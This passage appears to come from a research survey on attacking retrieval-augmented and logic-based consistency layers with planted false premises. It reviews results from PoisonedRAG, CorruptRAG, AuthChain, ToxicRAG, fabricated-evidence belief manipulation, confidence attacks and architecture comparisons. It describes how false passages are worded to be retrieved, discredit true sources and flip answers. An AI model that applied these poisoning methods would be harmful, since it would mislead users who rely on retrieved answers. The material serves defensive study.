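*The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2007) illustrates this with three friends planning a holiday. They have to decide whether to take a long break, whether to go to the seaside and whether to go to the mountains. Marie would accept a short break at home, a short break in the mountains, or a long break that takes in both the seaside and the mountains. Alain would accept a short break in the mountains or a long one at the seaside. Pierre would accept a short break at home or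 a long one at the seaside.

The distance between two plans, called the Hamming distance, is the number of decisions on which they differ. Each friend's distance from a plan is the distance from that plan to the nearest one the friend would accept, and the group chooses the plans with the lowest total distance across all friends. Marie lies by leaving out the long break with both.

| Plan | Marie, honest | Marie, lying | Alain | Pierre | Total, honest | Total, lying |
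|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, at home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, mountains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, seaside | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Long, seaside and mountains | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The other four plans total 3 or 4 either way. If Marie is honest, three plans tie, including a long seaside break she doesn't want. If she hides one of her wishes, the seaside break moves further from her stated position and drops out of the tie, leaving two plans that both suit her.

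Whether a lie pays depends on what the liar wants. Everaere and colleagues used three main measures: whether the result is compatible with the liar's true position, whether it falls entirely within that position, and what share of the outcomes it allows are ones the liar accepts. Marie gains on the second measure and the third. These are the main results for five merging rules:

| What the rule chooses | When lying cannot help |
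|---|---|
| The outcomes that fully satisfy the most participants | Always, on all three measures |
| The outcomes with the smallest total Hamming distance | On all three measures if the liar truly accepts only one outcome. On the first two also if there are two participants and no outside constraints |
| The outcomes that keep the largest individual distance smallest, then the next largest | Only on the second measure, with two participants, no outside constraints and a liar who accepts one outcome |
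| Whatever follows from every consistent set of statements to which no other can be added | On the first two measures |
| Whatever follows from every consistent set with the most statements | In none of the cases examined |

The rule in the last row is close to the method in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*. A simple fix is to join all of a participant's statements into one, which the system accepts or rejects as a whole. The rule then becomes the one in the first row, and lying no longer helps. Everaere and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing choice blocks subtler manipulation. However, one mistaken sentence could then cause the system to discard everything else in a long and mostly accurate document.

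Strategy-proofness also depends on the measure. A fourth measure is how close the result comes to the liar's position when the two are incompatible. None of these rules is strategy-proof under that measure, even with two participants who each accept a single outcome.

On the first three measures, distance-based rules are safe against participants who understate their certainty. The danger comes from participants who overstate it. Under the total-distance rule, if any lie would succeed on the first two measures, so would a false claim to accept only one outcome.

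Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, discuss groups that vote on logically connected statements. Participants who want the group's verdicts to match their own on as many statements as possible have no reason to lie if the group decides each statement only by the votes on that statement, and extra votes for it never count against it. Majority voting meets both conditions, but its verdicts can contradict each other. In a standard example, two of three judges find that there was a contract and two find that the defendant broke a promise, but only one finds both. The majority therefore accepts each finding but rejects their combination.

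To remove contradictions like this one, a consistency layer has to let evidence about one statement change the verdict on another. It therefore loses the protection of judging each statement separately. No choice of weights avoids this, although some make the attack much harder.

### Bribery and extra questions

The Kemeny rule is a voting rule that works much like a consistency layer. It chooses the consistent set of verdicts that has the fewest total disagreements with the participants across all statements. This is a weighted MaxSAT problem in which each participant's verdict on each statement is a soft clause of weight 1 and the logical connections are hard clauses.

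de Haan (2016), in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, studied three ways to influence the result. A participant can lie, an outsider can bribe some participants and dictate their verdicts, or an outsider can change which questions the group considers. The last of these is called control, and it can work without anyone lying. Suppose three engineers assess a bridge:

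| | Safe | Heavy traffic | Thin deck | Soft ground | Shallow foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Engineer 2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Engineer 3 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The engineers all agree that a bridge is unsafe if it has a thin deck and heavy traffic, or shallow foundations in soft ground. If the only question is whether the bridge is safe, the answer is yes by two votes to one. Now an outsider adds the other four questions, which ask whether the deck is thin, the traffic heavy, the foundations shallow and the ground soft. A majority answers yes to each, but the bridge can't be safe if all four answers are yes. To keep "safe", the group must overrule two of those majorities, which gives at least seven disagreements between the group's answers and the individual engineers' answers. Calling the bridge unsafe gives only six,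 so the verdict changes although no engineer has changed an opinion. Adding only the deck and traffic questions would have produced a tie.

De Haan proved that deciding whether any of these strategies can work is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This class is thought to be harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Here, even checking a proposed strategy can mean solving an NP-complete problem. The result holds for bribery even in a group of three where the outsider can bribe only one member. Endriss and colleagues proved that deciding whether lying can work is NP-complete under a simpler procedure, in which the group votes on the premises and derives the conclusions from them.

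These results give a consistency layer little protection. They show that no efficient method works for every possible problem, unless widely held assumptions about these classes are wrong, and both papers warn against treating this worst-case hardness as security in practice. An attacker needs a method for only one problem, which may be small.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for the largest set of retrieved documents that don't contradict each other. This problem is NP-hard, but that matters little at small sizes. RAG systems usually retrieve at most 20 documents, and trying every combination takes milliseconds for a few dozen documents.

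A layer also has to solve its MaxSAT problem quickly enough to answer users, so an attacker with a copy of the system can test each set of planted premises about as quickly. The attacker doesn't need to find the smallest set that works. In the whale example, an attacker who suspects that three or four pairs would be enough can plant six.

Lying participants also differ from attackers who plant premises. In the theory of merging, the number of participants is fixed, and a liar replaces one report with another. Someone who can publish web pages can add new sources, and enough false participants can defeat even the strategy-proof rule in the first row of the merging table. The theory also treats the logical connections as given, but a planted premise can add a new one. Bribery is a better model for an attacker who takes over a trusted source, and control resembles one who raises new questions.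 Neither covers an attacker who adds both facts and rules, because a bribed participant was already in the group and the extra questions in control draw on opinions that the participants already held.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used planted premises to change the output of a MaxSAT layer that repairs a model's beliefs. Li, Guo and Xu came closest in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026). They tested ReliabilityRAG and the majority-voting method RobustRAG, two systems that look for agreement among retrieved passages. For each question, they prepared three passages that supported the same false answer in different words. These competed with genuine passages for five places in the model's context.

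At least one planted passage got into the context in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%. Li, Guo and Xu found that the model gave the attacker's answer in 22.8% of cases with one planted passage in the context, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Across cases with at least one planted passage, the rate was 51.2%, compared with 57.6% for a system with no defense. The defenses also lowered accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 21.6%.

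The largest jump came between one planted passage and two, when the planted passages were still a minority. Shen and colleagues had proved that ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the honest documents if fewer than half of the documents are corrupted, but only if its contradiction test makes no mistakes, so that honest documents never appear to contradict one another. In practice, honest documents can point to different answers, and two planted passages that agree may then form the largest group. This fits the flip condition, in which the amount of genuine support matters as much as the number of planted pairs. The experiment can't test that condition because it used neither planted rules nor a weighted solver.

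*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) tested models with a layer of logical rules against a different attack, in which someone tampers with training so that a hidden trigger produces a chosen output. The rules could block outputs that broke them, but the attack could still produce outputs that satisfied them. Planted premises may be harder to stop because they can change what the rules permit.

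A direct test could start with BeliefBank, whose facts and rules are public. Researchers would replace its 2021 model with a current one, run the system without planted text, and record which answers were correct after the solver ran. They should use only the hand-labelled facts, because the other labels came from the rules. For each correct answer, they would compute the margin and then add planted pairs one at a time until the answer flipped.

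If the researchers set the weights themselves, the result follows from arithmetic, and running the experiment would mainly show how large the margins are. Kassner and colleagues reported accuracy and consistency but not margins, so it is unclear whether two pairs or twenty would reverse a typical correct answer. The experiment would be more informative if the researchers supplied ordinary sentences and let the system formalize and weigh them. Many of the sentences might never become usable premises, and others might get weights too low to affect the answer.

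The experiment would also have to separate the solver's errors from the model's, because planted text can change the answer through the solver or by directly influencing the model that reads it. It could compare four conditions, with planted text given to only the model, only the solver, both, or neither. The attack success rate would be the share of initially correct answers that changed to the attacker's chosen answer.

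Further comparisons would show what causes the flips. Restatements of one claim should flip answers as often as separate claims if the system doesn't merge them, and no more often than a single claim if it does. The same number of irrelevant false sentences should have almost no effect. The comparisons should also include true sentences about the same subject, because true premises can lead to a false conclusion, as when BeliefBank misclassified a rat as a cat.

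The case-file system in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* would be a useful second target because it treats every premise in the file as fixed. If the correct answer to a question is "unknown", one planted fact and one planted rule should be enough to replace it with a definite answer. If the genuine premises already settle the question, the planted pair would make the file contradict itself. No repair could then pass the solver's check, so the system should fall back on "unknown". A single pair could therefore suppress a correct definite answer, but no number of pairs could replace it with the opposite answer.

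## How planted text becomes a premise with a weight

In the whale example, every planted premise already had a weight. A real attacker can plant only ordinary sentences, and the system has to turn them into premises and give each one a weight. Planted text can reach the solver by four routes, and the layer's design determines which are open.

### Four routes into the solver

Planted text becomes a premise most directly when the system takes a sentence from the context and uses it as one. ConCoRD did this with the sentence about Australia's first capital. Mitchell and colleagues used a fixed set of candidate answers, so the model that produced them never received the added sentences, and the text affected the result only through the solver.

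Outside text can also affect beliefs indirectly, through the model's answers. If a model reads a planted page and then answers questions about whales, the page may change some of its answers, and the layer will store those answers as beliefs, even if none of the planted sentences become premises themselves. BeliefBank and REFLEX both take their beliefs from a model's answers. Neither put outside text in the model's context, but a version that added retrieved passages to its questions could be affected in this way.

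A layer that stores its beliefs can reuse them long after the planted text has left the context. In BeliefBank, for example, a wrong answer caused by a planted page would still have its label and weight. LogicVault and case-file repair also keep earlier answers.

Finally, a sentence can become a rule, such as "no animal with fins is a mammal", but only in a system that writes rules from text. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) and *SatLM* (2023) all use a language model to translate every sentence of a problem into logic.

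| Route | Designs that leave it open | What sets the weight |
|---|---|---|
| A context sentence becomes a premise | ConCoRD with added sentences, Logic-LM, LINC, SatLM, case-file repair | Nothing, because the solver can't reject the premise |
| Context changes the model's answers | BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX, if the model reads outside text before answering | The model's confidence in its answer |
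| The layer reuses a stored belief | BeliefBank, LogicVault, case-file repair | In BeliefBank, the model's confidence when it gave the answer |
| A sentence becomes a rule | Logic-LM, LINC, SatLM, case-file repair, and REFLEX if the model reads outside text while writing rules | In REFLEX, the model's confidence in the rule. In the others, nothing |

### Translating text into logic

In Logic-LM, the prompt explains the grammar of a logical language and gives a few worked examples. The model then writes the facts, such as MadeOfIron(Nails, True), the rules and the question in that language. A solver finds the answer, and a last step translates it into ordinary language. Across five sets of logic problems, this improved on the model's direct answers by an average of 39.2% and on its step-by-step reasoning by 18.4%. In SatLM, the model writes the facts and rules as Python code and keeps the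 original wording beside them as comments, which made the translations more faithful.

Pan and colleagues guarantee that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Here, a formulation is correct if it matches the text, even if the text is false.

Suppose a user asks whether coral is an animal. The system retrieves biology notes that contain the true rule that no animal has cell walls. Someone has added the false statement that coral has them.

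| Text | Translation |
|---|---|
| Coral has cell walls (planted) | HasCellWalls(coral) |
| No animal has cell walls | For every x, if HasCellWalls(x), then not Animal(x) |
| Is coral an animal? | Animal(coral)? |

The solver puts "coral" in place of x and concludes that coral is not an animal. The translation is exact and the derivation is valid, but the answer is wrong. The model may well classify coral as an animal, but that judgment is not among the premises. In a weighted layer, a judgment with a weight of 0.9 would outweigh a planted fact with a weight of 0.4. This solver can't reject any premise, so one false sentence is enough to make its answer wrong.

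If the notes also said that coral has no cell walls, the premises would contradict each other. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the solver could derive both answers. A system therefore needs to check that the premises are consistent before it accepts a verdict.

Logic-LM can correct bad translations by sending the solver's error messages back to the model, but a false premise in good logical form produces no error message.

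LINC handles bad translations by voting. The model translates the problem ten times, with some randomness, and a theorem prover labels the conclusion true, false or uncertain each time. The system discards translations with syntax errors and returns the most common label. With GPT-4, it correctly answered 98.3% of problems in a set of short, computer-generated sentences and 72.5% of problems written by experts, where ordinary step-by-step reasoning did about the same (75.3%).

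Many of LINC's mistakes came from information lost in translation. In one case, the text said that people gain knowledge when they read books and that Harry had read *Walden*. The translation never stated that Harry was a person, so the prover answered "uncertain". A planted sentence can fail in the same way. If the model translates "coral cells are walled" as a new property, unconnected to HasCellWalls, the rule won't apply.

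Voting reduces random translation errors, but it can't remove a planted sentence, because all ten translations start from the same text. Voting makes the more common result even more common. Suppose a planted sentence has a 70% chance of taking effect in each translation, independently of the others, and translations where it doesn't take effect give the right answer. The vote then gives the wrong answer about 90% of the time. If the chance is only 30%, the vote is wrong about 10% of the time.

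### Where the weights come from

Designers of weighted layers can get weights from several sources. They can use the probability that the model assigns to an answer, or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which is useful when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. For links between statements, they can use entailment scores, which are an NLI model's confidence that one sentence implies or contradicts another.

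Entailment scores are the easiest for an attacker to raise, because they don't depend on whether the premise is true. The false sentence "Sydney was Australia's first capital" contradicts the correct answer, "Melbourne", as clearly as a true sentence would contradict a wrong answer.

ConCoRD scores each candidate answer by the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). Suppose a model gives Melbourne a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.05. Their scores are 2.2 and −2.9, so Melbourne leads by 5.1. The system then adds the false sentence about Sydney and fixes it as true. The NLI model links this sentence to both answers, because it contradicts Melbourne and implies Sydney. Choosing Melbourne now means overriding both links. If the NLI model is 95% confident in each, each carries a penalty of 3.0. Together the penalties exceed Melbourne's lead, so Sydney wins. With only one link, the NLI model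 would have to be more than 99.4% confident for Sydney to win.

This calculation gives the model and the links equal influence. In practice, Mitchell and colleagues tuned the balance on questions whose added sentences all came from reliable documents, so their setting may work poorly on text that strangers can edit.

The other two kinds of weight depend on the model's own judgment. One might therefore expect planted premises to do little harm, because a model would have low confidence in false statements.

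### Evidence written to be believed

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this reply with a framework called MisBelief. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty, based on news articles on eight subjects. The easy claims contradicted well-known facts, and the hard ones stayed close to the source article but changed its conclusion.

GPT-4.1 then fabricated evidence for each claim in three roles. A planner drafted the evidence, a reviewer looked for conflicts with common knowledge, and a refiner rewrote it to remove them. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. Seven models, counting Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning as two, rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These were the average ratings for the hard claims:

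| Model | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | With evidence refined three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Without evidence, the models doubted the claims. First-draft evidence hardly changed that, and it made three of them more skeptical. Refined evidence moved every model from disbelief to belief. Wan and colleagues report an average rise of 93.0%, but the ratings themselves are more informative because percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1.

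Crossing the midpoint matters to a layer like BeliefBank because it stores each statement as true or false. Suppose it weights each statement by its rating's distance from 3, so that a rating of 1 or 5 gives a weight of 1.0. Qwen2.5-32B's average rating of 1.90 would enter a claim as false, and such claims would not count against a correct answer, however many there were. A rating of 3.69 would enter the claim as true with a weight of 0.35. Three separate claims with that weight, each linked to the answer by a strong rule, would outweigh a correct answer with a weight of 0.9.

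A single piece of refined evidence was enough to raise GPT-5's ratings by 85.4%. Five rounds of refinement on existing misinformation from 16 other datasets also raised ratings, by an average of 87.3%. The evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations across 800 requests, often from a cautious suggestion to a riskier one.

The test was harder than many real cases in one respect, because it gave the models no genuine evidence against the planted text. The claims also came from news stories, which a model's training may have covered only thinly.

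Wan and colleagues put a warning before each piece of evidence, describing the evidence's likely purpose. Warnings written by GPT-4.1 lowered the ratings by an average of 31.8%, but GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence. Warnings from Qwen2.5-72B lowered them by only 11.0%. Such warnings could also make a model doubt honest evidence, because honest evidence supports a claim just as openly.

### Consistent answers that collapse

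The attacker can also lower the weight of the correct answer. In a pilot test in *Illusions of Confidence?*, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 33.8% when the interfering text contained invented answers from other AI agents, all giving the same plausible wrong answer.

The main tests used 2,000 questions and four open models with 30 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers selected the questions it always answered correctly and ranked them by a score called neighbor-consistency belief. This score measures how well the model also knows about eight related facts per question. It multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. If a model always gets the main question and seven of eight related questions right, but gets the eighth right only 10% of the time, the score is 0.1 to the power of 1/8, or 0.75. If it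 never gets the eighth right, the score is zero.

The researchers then added text that favored a wrong answer. Some of it came from other agents, and some from sources that ranged from social media posts to academic papers. It didn't always contain false statements. If the right answer was Newton, the text might consist of accurate facts about Leibniz. The following table shows how much accuracy the models lost under pressure from other agents, for the top and bottom 35% of questions by neighbor score:

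| Model | Accuracy lost, high neighbor scores | Accuracy lost, low neighbor scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

These losses are much smaller than those in the pilot. Even when all six agents gave the wrong answer, Qwen3 got 62% right in the low-scoring group and 81% in the high-scoring group. The pilot result is therefore better read as a bad case than a typical one. Accuracy was also much higher when just one of the six agents gave the right answer, so a single genuine passage in the context may help a lot.

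Even the smaller losses could change the outcome of a close case. In the whale example, it took three pairs of premises, at 0.4 each, to overturn an answer with a weight of 0.9. If the same text also made the model 28.8% less likely to give the correct answer, a layer that used repeated attempts would lower the answer's weight to about 0.64, and two pairs would be enough to overturn it. Two pairs would also be enough after a loss of 17.6%, which would lower the weight to 0.74.

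### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the confidence percentages that models state. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 questions from each of three sets and asked for confidence in four ways, including directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and as an average over several attempts. A program searched for small changes to a question that would most reduce the model's confidence while keeping the meaning close to the original.

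One version replaced, swapped and removed words. It lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 percentage points where it had any effect, and changed 42.0% of the answers that were originally correct. Older attacks that did not target confidence had lowered it by no more than 5%. In another attack, Obadinma and Zhu added a string of words, chosen by repeated trial, to the system prompt. This reduced Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points in one setup. Across all setups, the average reduction was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

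Stated confidence also depended little on the question. When the researchers deleted the question's words one by one, starting with the most important, average confidence stayed within 15 points of the original even after most of the words were gone. Phrases telling the model to change its confidence had a much larger effect. The results of a layer that uses these percentages as weights may therefore reflect the model's habits, or an instruction in its context, more than the evidence.

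These attackers could edit the question or the system prompt, which someone who can only plant a document can't do. They also planted no facts and only tried to lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu expect attacks that try to raise confidence to have less effect, since models usually state high confidence anyway. That does little to protect a consistency layer, because a model that is confident about nearly everything may give a planted statement a high weight without extra effort by the attacker.

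Common defenses, rewording the prompt or averaging over randomly altered copies of it, did little to weaken the attack and also changed the model's confidence on clean prompts.

### When a model doubts a false premise

A model's doubts can protect an answer only if the system uses them. Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM don't use the model's judgment of whether a premise is true, and entailment scores don't measure it. When the model's confidence sets a premise's weight, it protects best against bare claims and poor evidence, especially on familiar subjects. After three rounds of refinement, GPT-5 gave the hard health claims an average of 3.21, compared with 4.08 for sports. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, better-known facts also tended to hold up better, so an attacker who can choose the subject would do better with an obscure one.

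Stronger models did not have a clear advantage. After seeing refined evidence, GPT-5 rated the hard claims only slightly lower than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo did. Qwen2.5-72B gave false claims higher ratings than the 32-billion-parameter version, which Wan and colleagues take as evidence that larger models are more susceptible. But its ratings also started higher, and on the hard claims they rose by less (1.29 points against 1.79). Obadinma and Zhu's word-changing attack lowered average confidence by 4.8 points in GPT-4o and 4.7 in Llama-3-70B, compared with 7.6 in the two weaker models. None of the three studies tested a model newer than GPT-5.

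Results conflict on whether reasoning helps. Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more likely to believe fabricated evidence, but the reasoning version of Qwen3 resisted pressure from other agents better than the standard version. When the false text came from a named source, asking the standard version to think step by step raised its accuracy loss on facts with high neighbor scores from 14.6% to 33.9%. Asking it to reconsider an answer it had already given was more reliable. Under pressure from other agents, this reduced its accuracy loss on facts with low neighbor scores from 28.8% to 16.0%.

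Reasoning may help mainly when the model has something true to check a claim against, as it did on the simulated web pages. Without that, the model may use its reasoning to build on the false evidence.

A designer could avoid much of this by asking the model about each retrieved statement separately, without the surrounding text. The model would probably assign a low probability to coral having cell walls, so the planted fact would get a low weight. But the same test would also give a low weight to true statements that the model rates as unlikely. ConCoRD corrected "Canberra" to "Melbourne" only because it accepted a sentence that contradicted the model's preferred answer. Retrieval is most useful for facts missing from the model's training data, such as a new price or a company's internal policy, and for those facts the model's confidence can't separate a true statement from a planted one.

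## False passages in retrieved documents

A system has to retrieve a false sentence from a document collection before that sentence can become a premise. Most research on this step concerns ordinary RAG systems, which have no solver. The reported success rates therefore show how easily false passages reach the context and how well they compete with genuine ones there, but not how often a consistency layer would flip an answer.

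### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

This work starts from an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues described in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They argued that for the attack to work, the search must return the false passage for the attacker's chosen question, and the passage must then lead the model to the attacker's answer.

A passage that meets one of the two conditions can fail the other. A typical retriever turns the question and every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A copy of the question is the closest match, but it contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted such copies, they filled the context every time, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from the question followed by about 30 words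 of false text that GPT-4 had written to support the wrong answer.

Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia passages) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million web passages). For each collection they chose 100 questions, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five false passages per question. The system retrieved five passages at a time. In the main test, the attacker could not see the collection, the retriever or the model. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer. With Google's PaLM 2, the success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Without planted passages, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly.

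Matching text in this way can overstate success. When people checked GPT-4's responses on Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%. Some of the false passages set their claim in an alternate universe, and the model repeated that qualification along with the wrong answer.

When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved planted passages for only 0.3% of them, and the passages changed none of the answers. An operator who tested the system with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing. Zou and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

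The headline figures describe an extreme case, because planted passages took nearly all five places in the context. Such a test shows mainly that a model believes its sources when they all agree. A further experiment, which varied the number of planted passages among the five, is more useful for judging how planted and genuine evidence compete:

| Planted passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
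|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage succeeded about half the time. On Natural Questions, adding a second passage produced by far the largest gain, as in Li, Guo and Xu's later test of consistency-based defenses.

Simple countermeasures helped only a little. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead of five, only about a tenth of the context was false, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

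### Outnumbering, discrediting and outranking

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question, which takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. They found that most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they examined had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five, so five planted ones would outnumber the genuine evidence. They also wrote that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. The results in the table above suggest that this claim is too strong, although some of the four other passages in that experiment may have been irrelevant.

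Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants a single passage that describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the wrong one as the latest finding. The attacker needs to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. In one version, the passage follows a fixed template and affects only the question it was written for. In the other, a language model rewrites the passage as ordinary prose, which can also mislead the system on related questions. On Natural Questions, the first version succeeded 97% of the time and the second 95%.

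*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack that also plants one passage but tries to make the model prefer it to the genuine evidence and to the model's own knowledge. The passage presents a chain of supporting evidence in authoritative language. AuthChain outperformed earlier attacks across six models, including on questions that require several facts. The tests covered only factual questions and mainly used public sources such as Wikipedia. A private collection with strict checks on new content might be harder to poison.

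Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, combined the last two approaches. Their passage acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and attributes the new answer to a list of institutions. They compared it with the earlier attacks, allowing each only one planted passage per question. A judge model counted a success when the system adopted the false claim and had not already done so without the attack. The ranges cover four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

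| Attack, one passage each | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed formula | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The large gaps are probably real, but the ranking of the top attacks is uncertain. Each figure comes from one run, and the attacks may not have used the same questions. The collections were also tiny. The one for Natural Questions held at most 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, so a planted passage often competed with only one genuine passage.

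On MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG got a planted passage into the context for 88% of questions but succeeded on at most 43%. ToxicRAG did so for only 66% but succeeded on 61–63%, so its passages seem to have changed the answer nearly every time they reached the context.

In a weighted solver, each approach would act on a different part of the flip condition. Suppose three genuine passages each supply one premise supporting the correct answer, and each premise has a weight of 0.6, for a total of 1.8. For simplicity, the answer has no weight of its own, no premise can weigh more than 1.0, and the rules have weights high enough not to affect the result.

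| Attack | Weight against the answer | Weight for the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary false passages at 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | rejected |
| One authoritative false passage at 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | kept |
| One false passage at 0.7 that lowers each genuine premise to 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | rejected |

When weights are capped, planted passages that are outnumbered can't win on authority alone, but they can win by discrediting the genuine ones. This works only if the system reads the passages together when it sets their weights. If it weighs each passage separately, the genuine premises keep their weight of 0.6 and the attack fails.

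One passage can also supply several premises. ToxicRAG's passages name up to 15 institutions by default. Changing the requested number to between 5 and 25 had little effect on the language model, presumably because it treated the list as a single claim of consensus. A solver that received each endorsement as a separate premise would add up the weights of all 15. A source cap would limit the total, because the endorsements come from one document.

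### Which system designs resist better

All these attacks were developed mainly against systems that retrieve passages once and answer from them. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, asked whether other designs would do better against a single planted passage, and compared four:

- Plain RAG puts the ten best-matching passages into the context, and the model answers in one step.
- Agentic RAG lets the model choose its own searches, open individual documents and decide when it has enough evidence.
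- Multi-agent debate, based on a system named MADAM-RAG, gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies answer, read one another's responses and revise their own over several rounds. Another copy then writes the final answer.
- A recursive language model receives every passage from all the articles that the search touches, typically about 2,600 passages. It writes code to search and compare them and calls itself on smaller parts.

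All four designs used GPT-5-mini and answered the same 921 Natural Questions queries. For every query, a passage with the correct answer was among the ten best matches. Korn tested each design with no planted passage, with a plainly written false passage, and with the rewritten version of CorruptRAG. Both kinds of planted passage supported the same wrong answer.

The success rates below cover only questions that a design answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted passage. The last column covers all 921 questions, so it includes some mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

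| Design | Correct without attack | Success of plain false passage | Success of CorruptRAG | Wrong answers under CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 668 |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 270 |
| Multi-agent debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 14 |
| Recursive model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 269 |

Korn concludes that design matters a great deal, since CorruptRAG's success rate differed by nearly 58 points between plain RAG and the recursive model. The agentic and recursive designs clearly did better than plain RAG. The other three designs, including debate, are harder to compare with one another because the success rates appear to include responses that offered both answers without choosing. Debate produced only 14 wrong answers, but CorruptRAG's success rate against it across all 921 questions was 51.9%, almost exactly how often the debate system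 hedged (52.2%).

The same point narrows the gap between the agentic and recursive designs. Both gave wrong answers to about 29% of questions. The attack success rate is lower for the recursive model mostly because it hedged less often, on 1.5% of questions compared with 18.2% for the agentic system. A hedged answer at least warns the user, so the agentic design may be nearly as safe in practice. It was also much faster than the recursive model, with a median of 11.0 seconds per question compared with 79.5. Plain RAG took 6.4 seconds.

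Debate avoided wrong answers largely by hedging or giving no answer, which it did on 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Korn's version differed from the original MADAM-RAG, whose reported results were better, so the implementation may be the cause.

Korn also examined why CorruptRAG beat the plain false passage. One reason is retrieval. CorruptRAG's passage begins with the question, and the search found it almost every time, while three of the designs retrieved the plain passage for only about 61.5% of questions. To isolate the effect of the wording, Korn looked only at questions for which the system had retrieved both passages in their separate tests. Subtracting this effect from the total gap leaves the part due to retrieval:

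| Design | CorruptRAG's total advantage | Due to wording | Due to retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.2 points | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| Agentic RAG | 34.5 points | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Multi-agent debate | 17.7 points | −1.8 | 19.5 |
| Recursive model | 8.4 points | 8.2 | 0.2 |

In the debate system, the discrediting language gave the attacker no measurable advantage. This fits the solver example, since each copy of the model begins with one passage and has no competing source to distrust. The agentic system read passages together, and its extra searches didn't protect it from the discrediting language. When it answered wrongly, it repeated some of the attack's characteristic wording 63% of the time, compared with 34% for plain RAG.

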